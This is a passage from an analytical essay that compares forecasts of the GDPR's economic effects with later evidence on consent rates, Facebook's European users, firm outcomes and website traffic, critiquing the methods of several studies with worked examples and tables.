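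A better sample of the public came from the research firm GfK, which had surveyed 11,020 people in 11 European countries for IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's association. Digiday reported that 20% were happy to share data with third parties for advertising, 42% were happy to share their browsing data for advertising in return for free content, and 69% would allow access to their browser data in exchange for a free service. A forecaster could have used this survey to predict a consent rate anywhere from 20% to 69%, depending on which question seemed most like a real consent screen.

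The rates that websites later reported vary even more. The Lowdown Blog's *How a Tech Publisher Is Getting 95 Percent Consent To Ad Tracking* (2018) put typical consent at 70–80% among publishers using consent tools. Visitors to technology sites published by Future had ignored its consent banner because they thought it wasn't part of the site. Future replaced the banner with a short message that covered the page, and consent rose to 90%. Adding the company's logo and then each site's own logo raised it to 95%.

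At the other extreme, Saric's *Only 9% of visitors give GDPR consent to be tracked* reported that 9% of about 19,000 visitors to two sites consented when shown a test banner. About half ignored the banner, so the rate among those who answered was roughly 18%. CookieFirst's *The vast majority of European web users prefer to refuse tracking cookies* reported that researchers at Bochum and Michigan ran a field study of consent notices and concluded that only 0.1% of people would accept every category of cookie if they had a fair choice.

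None of these rates represents Europe as a whole. Publishers who buy consent tools want high consent rates, and articles about their successes tend to feature the best results. Saric's two sites are a small sample, and he wrote as a critic of tracking. Still, the consent messages differed enough in design to explain much of the gap. Future's visitors had to respond to the message before they could read anything, while half of Saric's visitors carried on without responding.

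The industry expected lower consent rates than many publishers later reported. Its expectations may have been about right for the blunt question PageFair asked, since people given something closer to a free choice mostly refused or did not answer. But few publishers planned to ask so bluntly. In Digiday's *European publishers’ GDPR fears recede*, 67% planned to keep their existing consent banners, and 31% planned to rely on legitimate interests, which would let them avoid asking at all.

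### Facebook's forecast for one quarter

In April 2018, Facebook told investors that its number of European users might be flat to slightly down in the second quarter because of the GDPR (*META Q1 2018 Earnings Call*, 2018). MM+M (2018) reported in July that daily users in Europe had fallen from 282 million to 279 million, or 1.1%, the first quarterly fall since at least the end of 2009. Analysts had expected 279.4 million, according to PYMNTS's *Facebook Q2 Earnings*.

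Facebook had several advantages over the economists of 2012. It was forecasting only about two months ahead, in a quarter that had already begun. It had designed its own consent screens, so it didn't need to guess how firms would interpret the law. It had detailed records of how its users behaved and could see how they responded as it introduced the screens. It was also forecasting the number of daily users, which it would count itself using the same method as before. That number includes everyone who logs in, even if they refuse tracking, whereas visitors who refuse tracking drop out of a website's analytics.

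The forecast was also fairly easy to get right. "Flat to slightly down" would have covered any result from no change to a fall of perhaps 2%, and even a prediction of no change would have been off by only 1.1%. Getting the direction right was more impressive, because European daily users had grown every quarter for more than eight years. The analysts' forecast of 279.4 million was much more precise and was off by less than 0.2%, presumably with help from Facebook's warning.

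It is less clear that the GDPR caused the fall. David Wehner, Facebook's finance chief, told analysts that the declines were "purely due to the GDPR impact, not other engagement trends", according to the transcript quoted in Domain Mondo's *The Great Facebook GDPR Debacle* (2018). But MarTech's *As Facebook user and revenue growth slows in Q2* reported that the company blamed the GDPR for only one third of the fall of 3 million daily users. The one-third figure is probably an error. VentureBeat's *Facebook reports lower than expected growth after a quarter of data scandals* gives a separate fall of 1 million in monthly European users, which Facebook also attributed to the GDPR and which may have been mistaken for part of the daily figure.

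The Cambridge Analytica scandal creates a bigger difficulty, because Facebook's user total doesn't distinguish people who left in disgust in May from people who gave up at a consent screen. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spent 10 hours testifying to Congress in the quarter the GDPR took effect. MM+M noticed that Wehner didn't mention the British backlash on the July call.

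The United States and Canada offer a rough comparison, because they had the scandal without the GDPR. Facebook's daily users there stayed at 185 million. Subtracting that change of zero from Europe's fall gives an estimated effect of −3 million users, which supports Wehner. But the two regions were not on parallel trends, since North American use had been flat for some time while European use was growing. If Europe would otherwise have gained 2 million users, the combined effect of the law and any specifically European reaction to the scandal was −5 million. Facebook could have settled much of this uncertainty by publishing how many people saw its consent screens and never came back.

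Facebook's forecast of its user numbers was loosely correct. The company's explanation for those numbers is plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

### What later studies found about firms

The forecasts of 2012 and 2013 are much harder to score, partly because the law changed before it passed. The draft required every firm with at least 250 employees to appoint a data protection officer. The final law has no such threshold, and the duty depends instead on whether a firm's main activities involve large-scale monitoring or sensitive data. Part of the £160 million a year that the British ministry expected these officers to cost therefore presumably came from a rule that never applied. The change matters less for Christensen and colleagues' estimate for smaller firms, because the draft required those firms to appoint an officer only if their main activities involved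 monitoring people, and the final law has a similar test. The Commission can fairly claim the saving from ending general notifications, because the law did end them. Checking its estimate that replacing national laws would save €2.9 billion would require knowing what firms had spent on adapting to each of those laws, and most firms in the ICO's survey did not know what they spent on data protection.

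Economists have studied outcomes that early forecasters mostly did not predict. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, used difference-in-differences to compare investment deals in the EU and the United States. In an early version, they found that the EU had 17.6% fewer deals a week than the comparison implied, and that the average deal raised 39.6% less. If investors moved money from European to American start-ups, American deals rose because of the law and the estimate overstates the European loss. The study also covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strict regulators would be.

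The most dramatic result is about apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. The study relied mainly on changes over time because an app store that serves Europe has no obvious group of unaffected apps. France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, questions the interpretation in *GDPR* (2025), a paper on the law's economic effects. It argues that the study picked up Google's own actions in running its store, which may differ from what the law required. That would make the result a less reliable guide to the effects of another law, because a store owner might react differently next time.

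*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. EU firms reduced their data storage by 26% and their processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. The researchers estimated that the GDPR acted like a 20% rise in the cost of data. This is probably the clearest evidence that firms changed what they did, though some may have moved data to other providers. The law was also partly meant to reduce storage, since it requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need. The fall in storage can't be counted as an economic loss without knowing what firms would have done with the data.

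For profits, the CNIL relies on a 2024 study by Frey and Presidente, who compared firms with more and less exposure to European markets before and after the law. They report that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% while their sales did not fall, which suggests that the law raised costs without driving customers away. An earlier working paper from the same project put the fall in profits at 8% across all exposed firms, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to the data and method.

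The CNIL concludes that the costs may have been smaller than the industry sometimes claims. It enforces the law, so it has an interest in that conclusion, much as Google and the US Chamber of Commerce had in high forecasts. It also argues that complaints about high compliance costs and complaints about weak enforcement cannot both be true of the same country at once. That seems wrong, because a firm can spend heavily on lawyers, paperwork and consent software and still track people who refuse.

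The CNIL's claims about GDP are better supported. It describes Bauer and colleagues' model as an exploratory attempt that later evidence has not confirmed, and says that nobody has yet measured the GDPR's effect on GDP convincingly. Most studies cover online advertising and other digital businesses, where the effects should be largest, and economists don't know how those effects spread to prices and other industries.

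Even the mildest scenario from 2013, a GDP loss of 0.4–0.7%, has been neither confirmed nor refuted. To test it, economists would need to estimate to within a few tenths of a percent what the EU's GDP would have been without the law. That is difficult because the law covered the whole EU at once, leaving no member state for comparison, and within two years the pandemic had changed GDP by many times the predicted loss.

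## Recorded traffic after the GDPR: lost visits or lost measurements

The ICO's 90% fall in recorded visits came from a single, unusual website. When the GDPR began to apply, economists could look for the same kind of fall at more than a thousand firms. In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024) used records from Adobe Analytics, a web analytics service, and found that recorded page views and recorded online sales from EU users each fell by about 12%.

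Adobe collects its records through code on a firm's website. When someone opens the site, the code gives the browser an identifying number and sends a record of each action to Adobe, which adds up the records for the firm. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2019), the earliest version of the study, defines a page view as a request for a full page and a visit as a series of page views without a 30-minute break. The final version covers 1,084 firms from January to September of 2017 and 2018, which includes about four months under the GDPR. Adobe also recorded sales for 353 of the firms.

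Recorded revenue, like recorded traffic, can leave out people who refuse tracking. If one of them buys a coat, the sale appears in the shop's accounts but may be missing from Adobe's figure. The sample also excludes firms that stopped using Adobe, so any records lost that way would be in addition to the 12%.

### The same sites a year earlier

Goldberg and colleagues used a form of difference-in-differences with the same websites in 2017 as the comparison group. Before the GDPR applied, recorded page views in 2018 were about 5% higher than in the same weeks of 2017. If that difference had continued, a site with 100,000 weekly page views in the summer of 2017 would have recorded about 105,100 a year later. The estimates imply that such a site recorded about 92,900, which is 11.7% fewer than that.

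This comparison allows for seasonal patterns, such as people browsing less in August. It also avoids the problem of finding a country that the GDPR did not affect. But it assumes that nothing else changed traffic in the summer of 2018 compared with the summer before, and 2018 had a football World Cup. Goldberg and colleagues therefore tried several other comparisons:

| Comparison | Recorded page views | Recorded revenue |
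|---|---|---|
| Same sites in 2017 (preferred) | −11.7% | −13.3% |
| Same, leaving out four weeks on each side of the start date | −16.0% | −16.1% |
| North American visitors to the same sites in 2018 | −8.1% | −5.6% |
| Change among EU visitors since 2017, minus the change among North Americans | −5.4% | −13.9% |
| Synthetic control built from the 2017 records | −8.7% | −1.4% |

Recorded page views fell in every version, though by very different amounts. The fourth row gives the most reason to doubt the 12% figure. Page views from North Americans, whom the law was not written to protect, also fell by about 6.5% compared with what 2017 would predict, more than half the size of the European fall. Goldberg and colleagues attribute this to global firms applying their new privacy settings everywhere. That is plausible, but something unrelated to the GDPR could have reduced page views on both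 continents. North American revenue showed no clear fall, which is a little hard to reconcile with their explanation, although the revenue figures cover fewer firms.

The revenue estimate is weaker than the page-view estimate. When the researchers applied the synthetic control method to groups of sites that no law had affected, 22.4% of the tests produced errors as large as the revenue result, while only 0.2% produced errors as large as the page-view result.

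### Two causes of one fall

Even if the GDPR caused the whole 12%, the figure combines two effects:

$$\text{recorded traffic} = \text{actual traffic} \times \text{share recorded}$$

Refusals lower only the share recorded, as does a firm's decision to collect less data whatever its visitors choose. Suppose a site would have had 10,000 page views without the law and records 8,800 with it. Any of these combinations would explain the fall:

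| Change in actual page views | Actual page views | Share recorded | Recorded page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | 10,200 | 86.3% | 8,800 |
| None | 10,000 | 88.0% | 8,800 |
| −4% | 9,600 | 91.7% | 8,800 |
| −8% | 9,200 | 95.7% | 8,800 |
| −12% | 8,800 | 100% | 8,800 |

Campaigners for and against the law could both cite the 12% fall in recorded page views. The fall could be entirely in measurement, which would mean the law reduced tracking without driving readers away, or entirely in actual traffic, which would mean the site lost page views and the remaining visitors are tracked exactly as before.

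### Putting limits on each part

Goldberg and colleagues could not observe the missing visits, but they had some evidence about them. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024), a later study of web traffic, reports that the average recorded visit contained 4.5% more page views after the GDPR. If the missing visits had been typical, this average would have stayed the same, so they probably contained fewer page views than most. This limits how many of them could belong to people who left.

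The online appendix gives the example of an invented site. Before the law, the site records 900 visits with 4 page views each, or 3,600 page views. Afterwards it records 600 visits with 5 page views each, or 3,000 page views. So 300 visits and 600 page views are missing.

At one extreme, all 300 missing visits took place, but the visitors refused tracking. They viewed 2 pages per visit, and a third of visits went unrecorded.

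At the other extreme, as many people as possible left, which means that as few as possible refused. Some must have refused, because under the method's assumptions only refusals can raise the average from 4 pages to 5. The fewest refusals are needed if those visits were as short as they could be, at one page each. If $r$ is the share of the original visits whose visitors would refuse, and the rest contain 5 pages each, then

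$$1 \times r + 5 \times (1 - r) = 4, \quad \text{so} \quad r = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

That makes 225 visits by people who would refuse and 675 by people who would consent. But the site recorded only 600 visits with consent, so 75 of the 675, or one in nine, no longer took place. The method assumes that visits by people who would refuse fell at the same rate, which removes another 25 visits.

| What happened to the visit | Visits | Pages per visit | Page views |
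|---|---|---|---|
| Took place, with consent | 600 | 5 | 3,000 |
| Took place, without consent | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Lost, would have had consent | 75 | 5 | 375 |
| Lost, would not have had consent | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Total before the law | 900 | 4 | 3,600 |

Actual page views fell by 400 out of 3,600, or 11.1%. The true fall for this site is therefore between zero and 11.1%, although recorded page views fell by 16.7%.

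These limits depend on assumptions about people who can't be observed. The method assumes that the law attracts no new visits, that the remaining visits are as long as before, and that the people who leave are otherwise typical. The last assumption is doubtful. If all 300 missing visits came from people with little interest in the site who gave up when they saw a banner, the records would look the same, but actual page views would have fallen by the full 16.7%. Miller and colleagues consider something like this likely, since the people who get least from a website have the least reason to put up with a consent request.

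### Checking the published range

For the real websites, Miller and colleagues summarise the published result as an actual effect on page views of between 0 and −8.1%. The zero comes from the method, which starts by supposing that nobody left. The −8.1% is an estimate, and the study's own formulas offer a way to check it. The largest possible actual fall follows from the highest and lowest refusal rates that fit the data:

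$$\text{largest actual fall} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{highest refusal rate}}{1 - \text{lowest refusal rate}}$$

In the invented example, this gives 1 − (2/3)/(3/4), or one in nine, as before.

Different versions of the study put different refusal rates into this formula. *Regulating Privacy Online*, a 2019 working paper by Shriver, Goldberg and Johnson, estimated that between 4% and 15% of users opted out, which would allow an actual fall of up to 11.5%. *Balancing act*, Goldberg's January 2023 policy brief for Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, gave a range of 0.6% to 11.7%, which would allow a fall of up to 11.2%. A ceiling of 8.1% requires a narrower range, such as 4% to 11.8%. That is possible, but the ceiling is sensitive to revisions that hardly changed the headline estimate of 12%. The 8.1% ceiling is easy to confuse with the estimated fall in *recorded* page views when North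 Americans are used for comparison, which is also 8.1%.

In the first version of their study, in 2019, Goldberg and colleagues used 1,508 sets of records and found a fall of about 10% but no change in page views per visit. A change appeared only in later versions. Without one, the method can't show that anyone refused consent, and the whole recorded fall could be people leaving. A cautious forecaster would therefore treat 8.1% as the published worst case and 11.7% as the worst case if the assumptions about missing visitors are wrong.

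The study's bounce rates also point towards the smaller losses. The bounce rate is the share of visits that end after a single page, and before the GDPR it averaged 42%. In the worst case, everyone who refuses views exactly one page. If 4% of visits were of this kind and vanished from the records, the bounce rate would drop to about 39.6%. It fell by only 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from no change. So people who refused probably viewed more than one page on average, which would mean that more people refused, and fewer left, than the worst case assumes. The calculation is rough, because banners could have driven some people away after one page and pushed the bounce rate back up.

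### Evidence that some visits were lost

Some visits were probably lost too, since the fall in Adobe's data varied with how people reached the site. Page views from people who had clicked on a display advertisement fell by about 26%, compared with 8.5% for people who came to the site directly.

Goldberg and colleagues reasoned that refusals of consent to tracking should affect every route to a site, while the GDPR's limits on using personal data should mainly affect advertising and email. They treated the fall in the other routes as refusals and counted only the extra fall in advertising and email as lost visits, which gave a deliberately low estimate of the actual loss. Advertising and email bring in a small part of total traffic, so this minimum is small. In a Marketing Science Institute interview, *How the GDPR Impacted Firms’ Online Visibility and Revenues* (2021), Johnson put it at about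 half a percent of page views and revenue. Goldberg's policy brief gives 0.4% of revenue, or about $360 a week for an average firm.

This argument holds only if people who arrive through advertisements are at least as willing to consent as other visitors. They might be less willing, because many have never heard of the site and have little reason to trust it. The evidence from email has also weakened. In the interview, Johnson said traffic from email and display advertising had fallen by something like 20%, but in the published appendix page views from email are down only about 10%, hardly more than direct traffic. The case for an actual loss of visits now depends mostly on display advertising.

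Goldberg and colleagues also used the bounce rate to test whether consent banners drove people away. If banners had interrupted many visits, more visitors would have left after one page, and they found no sign of this. But few of these banners required an answer. Only three sites showed the pattern expected from a strict opt-in, where recorded page views fell by more than half and the bounce rate fell by more than 20 percentage points. The others seem to have recorded visitors unless they objected. The test is therefore good evidence about the mild banners of 2018, but it provides very little evidence about a screen that blocks the page until the visitor chooses.

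### The travellers who stayed visible

Aridor, Che and Salz (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Data Privacy Regulation*, studied a company that stood between travel websites and advertisers. According to Johnson's review, travel agencies around the world sent the company records of each user's searches, which it used to predict who was likely to buy and to target its offers. Because travel sites often have a separate version for each country, it was fairly clear where the GDPR applied. They compared the EU versions with sites in other northern countries, where people book holidays at similar times of year.

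After the GDPR, the company received data on fewer users from the EU, which the researchers attribute to people refusing consent. The users it could still see had longer search histories, which make it easier to predict what someone will buy. However, the company could no longer sell advertisers access to the people who had refused.

The average recorded history could become longer even if nobody searched differently. Some people had already been protecting their privacy by deleting cookies. A site gives a returning visitor a new identifier if the old cookie is gone, so one person can look like several who each visited briefly. When these people could refuse tracking instead, their short histories disappeared from the data.

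In an invented example, ten people each visit a travel site four times a month. Eight never delete their cookies, and two delete them after every visit. The company sees 40 visits from 16 apparent users, because the two careful people look like eight. After the law, these two refuse tracking. The company now sees 32 visits from 8 users:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People visiting | 10 | 10 | None |
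| Recorded visits | 40 | 32 | −20% |
| Apparent users | 16 | 8 | −50% |
| Visits per apparent user | 2.5 | 4 | +60% |

A fifth of the people had refused tracking and nobody had changed their habits, but an analyst with only these records might conclude that half the users had left and the rest had become much more interested in travel.

The researchers' other explanation is that people who like a site may be more willing to use it and to accept its cookies. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the change comes from deleted cookies, the old records overstated the number of users and understated how active each one was, so the new records describe individuals more accurately. If keen users are more likely to consent, the new records overstate how active the average visitor is. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the length of the histories alone how much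 each contributes.

### Forecasting from people who said yes

Economists call this difference between consenting users and everyone else a selection problem. It can mislead anyone who uses data from consenting users to predict what everyone will do. Take the invented site with 900 visits and suppose that nobody left. Its owner counts all 900 visits from the server's log, sees that visitors who consented viewed 5 pages each, and predicts 4,500 page views. That forecast is 25% higher than the true number, 3,600, because visitors who refused viewed only 2 pages each.

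Even with data from a million consenting visitors, the owner would know their average precisely but still be wrong about everyone else. The error can also change whenever the consent screen does. If a clearer "refuse" button lowers consent from 90% to 60%, the additional people who refuse may be ordinary visitors, unlike the determined few who refused before. A correction based on the old screen would then be wrong for the new one. To measure the error, the owner needs information that doesn't depend on consent, such as the shop's order book or the server's count of pages sent.

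### What the 12% can predict

The 12% drop is a reasonable starting point for predicting how much a site's recorded traffic will fall if a similar law takes effect and most sites track people until they object. The prediction should be a range, since the study's page-view estimates run from 5% to 16%. The recorded drop should be larger for small sites. Below the median size, recorded page views fell by 13.4% and recorded revenue by 16.7%, compared with 9.9% and 7.9% above it. Goldberg thinks larger firms find it easier to get consent.

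Enforcement also matters. Goldberg and colleagues measured strictness with a 2008 survey that asked organisations how rigorously their country applied data-protection law. Their estimates imply that recorded page views fell by about 7% in a country of average strictness and about 12% in one that was one standard deviation stricter. National income explains part of that gap. The 12% figure is no guide to losses where a regulator insists on a real opt-in. Those losses could be closer to the ICO's, as they seem to have been at the three strict sites.

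The study can't predict how many people will leave. For a site that expects 100,000 weekly page views, a fall of 11.7% means the software will record about 88,300. If the published range is right, the actual number will be between 91,900 and 100,000. Narrowing that range requires a different source, such as a volunteer panel.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how the site earns money. A shop still gets paid when an untracked customer buys something, so it needs to know how many people have stopped visiting. A publisher that sells targeted advertising loses some income whether a reader leaves or only refuses tracking, so the 12% is closer to the number it needs. But the 12% isn't a forecast of lost revenue, because untracked readers still see advertisements, even if advertisers pay less to reach them.

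## Visits to websites in the eighteen months after the GDPR

A website's own analytics can miss visitors who refuse tracking, but some companies estimate traffic from other data. SimilarWeb, for example, combines browsing data from about a million people who have installed its browser extension with data from internet providers and other partners. Miller and colleagues used SimilarWeb's estimates to study visits to 6,387 popular websites from July 2017 to December 2019. They estimate that the GDPR reduced visits to the average website by 4.88% over the first three months after it took effect and by 10.02% over the first eighteen.

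These estimates are meant to measure losses of actual traffic, unlike the 12% fall in recorded page views. They are much smaller than at least one forecast. In 2018, Mirreh predicted that websites could lose almost half their traffic because firms would find it harder to win people back with targeted advertising, according to *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (Schmitt, Miller and Skiera, 2021), an earlier version of the same study.

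### Four groups of visits

Miller and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular websites in each of 13 countries: 11 EU members, Switzerland and the United States. They split each site's visits into two series, one from the EU country where the site was most popular and one from the United States. After dropping duplicates and series with little traffic, they had 9,758 series in four groups:

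| | Users in the EU | Users outside the EU (Americans) |
|---|---|---|
| EU website | GDPR applies (3,641 series) | GDPR applies (2,540 series) |
| Non-EU website | GDPR applies (1,876 series) | Control group (1,701 series) |

The GDPR covers American visits to European sites because a firm based in the EU must obey it for all its customers. The study counts a series as treated even if the site ignored the law, so it estimates the effect of being subject to the law rather than of complying with it.

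The study classified sites as EU or non-EU by the location of their servers. This method is doubtful because the GDPR covers firms established in the EU wherever they process data. A French newspaper that rents servers in Virginia would count as a non-EU site, and its American readers would join the control group even though the law protects them. This seems to have happened often. Of the 1,701 sites in the control group, 1,104 also had EU visitors, and half of those got more than 88% of their visits from the EU. Nearly a third of the control group therefore consists of American visits to sites with an overwhelmingly European audience.

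The researchers also dropped any series that had a month with no visits. This removed sites that closed, and probably some that blocked Europeans to avoid the law, so the study may miss some of the most extreme responses.

### Predicting visits without the law

For each treated series, Miller and colleagues chose five control series from the same industry whose ups and downs before the law were most similar. They then used a generalised synthetic control, which predicts what the treated series would have done without the law. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

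$$\ln(Y_{it} + 1) = \delta_{it} D_{it} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \lambda_i' f_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $Y_{it}$ | Visits in series $i$ in week $t$; adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero |
| $D_{it}$ | 1 once the GDPR applies to the series, otherwise 0 |
| $\delta_{it}$ | The law's effect on that series in that week |
| $\alpha_i$ | The usual level of the series |
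| $\gamma_t$ | Anything that raised or lowered all series by the same percentage that week |
| $f_t$ | Patterns over time that several series share |
| $\lambda_i$ | How strongly series $i$ follows each of those patterns |
| $\varepsilon_{it}$ | Chance variation |

Ordinary difference-in-differences has only $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_t$, so it assumes that a heatwave, for example, reduces visits to every site by the same percentage. Here, $\lambda_i$ allows the percentage to be larger for a streaming site than for a weather site. The method estimates the shared patterns from the control series and uses the weeks before the law to estimate how closely the treated series follows them. The effect, $\delta$, is the difference between the logs of actual and predicted visits. If the model predicts 100,000 visits and 90,000 take place, $\delta$ is ln(0.9), or −0.105, which is a 10% fall.

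### How the loss changed over time

Each headline figure is an average over the whole period since the law began to apply. Miller and colleagues also estimated the effect in each shorter period:

| Months after the GDPR | Average site, these months only | Median site, these months only | Average site, since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | −4.88% | −3.49% | −4.88% |
| 4–6 | −8.18% | −7.43% | −7.22% |
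| 7–9 | −10.68% | −10.88% | −9.07% |
| 10–12 | −8.59% | −10.29% | −9.57% |
| 13–18 | −7.97% | −10.68% | −10.02% |

The average loss in the last six months was 7.97%, so the 10.02% is not the loss that sites had reached by month 18. The median change stayed close to −10.5% from month 7 onwards, so the typical site hardly recovered, and a minority of sites that did well pulled up the average.

The 10.02% is also larger than the average of the periods it covers, which is about 8%, because the researchers averaged each site's logarithms before converting them to percentages. Suppose a site's visits are 50% below the prediction in half the weeks and 50% above it in the other half. The site has lost nothing overall, but averaging the logarithms gives a loss of 13%. On the 1,104 sites with both European and American visits, Miller and colleagues also tried a method that compares ordinary averages.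 This reduced the estimated loss over 18 months from 12.50% to 9.41%, and the loss over three months from 7.18% to 2.54%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For a site owner who wants to know how many visits were lost because of the law, 8% is probably a better summary of the main result than 10%.

Over the 18 months, 55% of sites had a statistically significant loss of visits, 24% had a gain and 21% showed no clear effect. Miller and colleagues think people moved some of their browsing from one site to another. They may be right, but if something else affected a site and not its five comparison series, such as a redesign or a hit programme, their method counts that as an effect of the GDPR. Over 18 months, such events would push visits to most sites above or below the predicted level. Applying the method to sites the law did not cover would show how many appear to gain or lose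 visits anyway, and so how much of the 24% is due to these other causes.

The smallest tenth of sites in their industries had the largest percentage drop in visits, 21.49% over 18 months. The largest tenth lost 9.04%, and the sites just below them lost about 6–7%. Part of the loss among small sites may come from how the researchers chose the sample. They used lists of popular sites from April 2018, and a site near the bottom of a list may have been there only because its traffic was unusually high that spring. Visits to such a site would probably have fallen even without the GDPR.

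### Fewer people, or fewer visits from each

Total visits equal unique visitors, each counted once a month, multiplied by visits per visitor. In the first three months, unique visitors fell by 0.77% and visits per visitor by 1.62%. Over 18 months, unique visitors fell by 6.61% and visits per visitor by 0.59%, so sites were losing people, but those who remained came about as often as before.

The researchers calculated visits per visitor by dividing each site's visits by its unique visitors. If a site's visits fell by 10% and its unique visitors by 7%, its visits per visitor changed by 0.90/0.93 − 1, or −3.2%. The published averages do not follow this formula exactly, because an average of ratios differs from the ratio of the averages and because SimilarWeb reports unique visitors only for larger sites.

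Over 18 months, visits per visitor rose by 4.77% at sites that lost visitors and fell by 9.09% at sites that gained them. This fits Miller and colleagues' view that the least interested people leave first, but measurement error would produce the same pattern. If nothing changed at a site but SimilarWeb overestimated its unique visitors by 8% after the law took effect, the site would count as one that gained visitors, and its visits per visitor would appear to fall by 7.4%. Miller and colleagues point out a similar problem in their bounce-rate figures.

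### Why people might have stayed away

The timing of the fall in visits does not fit the explanation that consent banners drove people away. Among sites with records of banner use, the share with a banner rose from 38.9% to 61.9% around 25 May 2018 and reached only 66.1% by December. If banners were the cause, most of the loss should have come at once and then faded as people got used to them, but it roughly doubled over the following months. The typical site's bounce rate also fell slightly, whereas annoying banners should have raised it.

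Sites that never displayed a banner lost 18.9% of visits over 18 months, compared with about 7% for sites that did. Banners presumably don't protect traffic, so the two kinds of site must differ in other ways, such as size. The average visit length hardly changed, so worse personalisation doesn't seem to explain the loss.

Miller and colleagues favour two other explanations. Sites may have found it harder to attract people through targeted advertising, or the law may have made people warier of sites that collect data. The study can't separate these, because the data do not show how visitors reached a site. Visits fell less at sites with many advertisements on their home pages than at sites with few, but this does not rule out the advertising explanation, which concerns the advertisements a site buys elsewhere rather than those it displays.

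The evidence for wariness is mixed. Sites used for pleasure lost 15.2%, while more practical sites lost 8.1%, which makes sense if people give up the least useful sites first. Miller and colleagues also note that the loss peaked in months 7–9, around the time the French regulator fined Google €50 million, but nearly two-thirds of that period had passed before the fine on 21 January 2019. They estimate that European visits fell by a further 5.1% relative to American visits after the fine, but their calculation doesn't allow for a decline already under way. The fall was no larger in France than elsewhere.

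### Checking SimilarWeb's figures

If SimilarWeb stopped counting people who refused tracking, most of those it missed were Europeans, and the estimated fall in visits is too large. Miller and colleagues therefore describe their result as an upper bound with respect to measurement error. SimilarWeb told them that the GDPR had not affected its data, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. Better evidence is that only 19 of the 6,387 sites share their own analytics with SimilarWeb, so visitors missing from those analytics could hardly explain the result.

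The researchers also compared SimilarWeb with AGOF, a German industry body that counts page views anonymously and so does not need consent. Using AGOF's figures for 65 German sites, they estimated that the GDPR reduced page views by 3.47% over three months and 1.99% over six. SimilarWeb's figures for the same sites gave smaller reductions of 1.30% and 1.03%, so there was no sign that SimilarWeb's data exaggerated the losses. But the comparison covers only one country and ends in December 2018, early in the period when the estimated losses were largest. It also includes too few sites to detect a small error.

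The data could also understate the loss. If most people who abandoned websites over privacy would never install a browser extension that shares their browsing, this part of SimilarWeb's data would not include them.

### How much depends on the Americans

Johnson warns that because the GDPR covers most of Europe, any other large shock to the EU after May 2018 would bias many studies of the law. A change confined to the comparison countries would do the same. On the non-EU sites in Miller and colleagues' data, average weekly visits changed as follows:

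| Visitors to non-EU sites | Before the GDPR | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the EU | 1,578,877 | 1,567,548 | −0.7% |
| From outside the EU | 2,190,523 | 2,424,430 | +10.7% |

European visits hardly changed, and almost all of the gap comes from growth in American visits. The gap measures the law's effect only if European visits would have grown as fast as American visits without the law. These averages depend heavily on a few enormous sites, so they cannot replace the main estimate, but they show how much the choice of comparison group matters.

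One of the researchers' checks uses the same method as Goldberg and colleagues, comparing each treated site with itself a year earlier rather than with the Americans. The estimated loss is 9.76% over roughly the first 12 months, almost the same as the main estimate for that period. This is the best evidence that visits to these sites fell and did not just grow more slowly than visits elsewhere. However, part of the check compares early 2019 with early 2018, which is about when the sites qualified for the April list.

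Control sites may also have changed because of the GDPR, which would make the estimated loss too small. The researchers checked archived copies of 85 control sites and found that 94% had not changed their privacy notices or settings. They then removed every control site with any EU visitors. In a version of the model that estimates all sites together, this raised the estimated loss over 18 months from 13% to 25%. They take this as a sign that their main estimate is cautious, but warn that the remaining control sites are of a different kind. The increase also suggests that the estimate depends greatly on which control sites are used.

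Miller and colleagues regard the link between a site's losses and its share of European visitors as strong evidence that the law caused the losses. Among the 1,104 sites with both European and American visitors, they measured how far European visits fell behind American visits to the same site over three months. The gap averaged 0.9% in the quarter of sites with the smallest European share and 19.2% in the quarter with the largest. However, American visits grew fastest at sites with a large European share, which widens the gap even if European visits don't change. When the researchers instead compared European visits with visits to control sites that had no European visitors, the sites with a larger European share lost less over three months, 0.17% compared with 3.85%.

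The study also tested false start dates, which should show no effect. The estimated effect fell steadily from +12.8% for a start in October 2017 to −3.1% for a start in April 2018. None of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the April one was close to being so. European visits may have begun to fall behind before the GDPR applied.

Taken together, the checks indicate that popular sites probably lost some visits, but the size of the loss is much less certain than the narrow published range of 9.18–10.79% suggests.

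### Studies with different answers

*Privacy Regulations and Online Search Friction* (Zhao, Yildirim and Chintagunta, 2021) reports an apparently opposite result. The study followed 6,000 volunteers in Britain, Spain, the United States and Brazil from the end of January to the start of September 2018. Relative to the Americans and Brazilians, the Europeans visited 14.9% more distinct websites a week after the GDPR and spent 44.8% more time online.

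But the Europeans actually visited fewer domains than before:

| Domains visited per week | Before the GDPR | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Spain | 53.20 | 50.99 | −4.2% |
| United States and Brazil | 63.09 | 58.58 | −7.1% |

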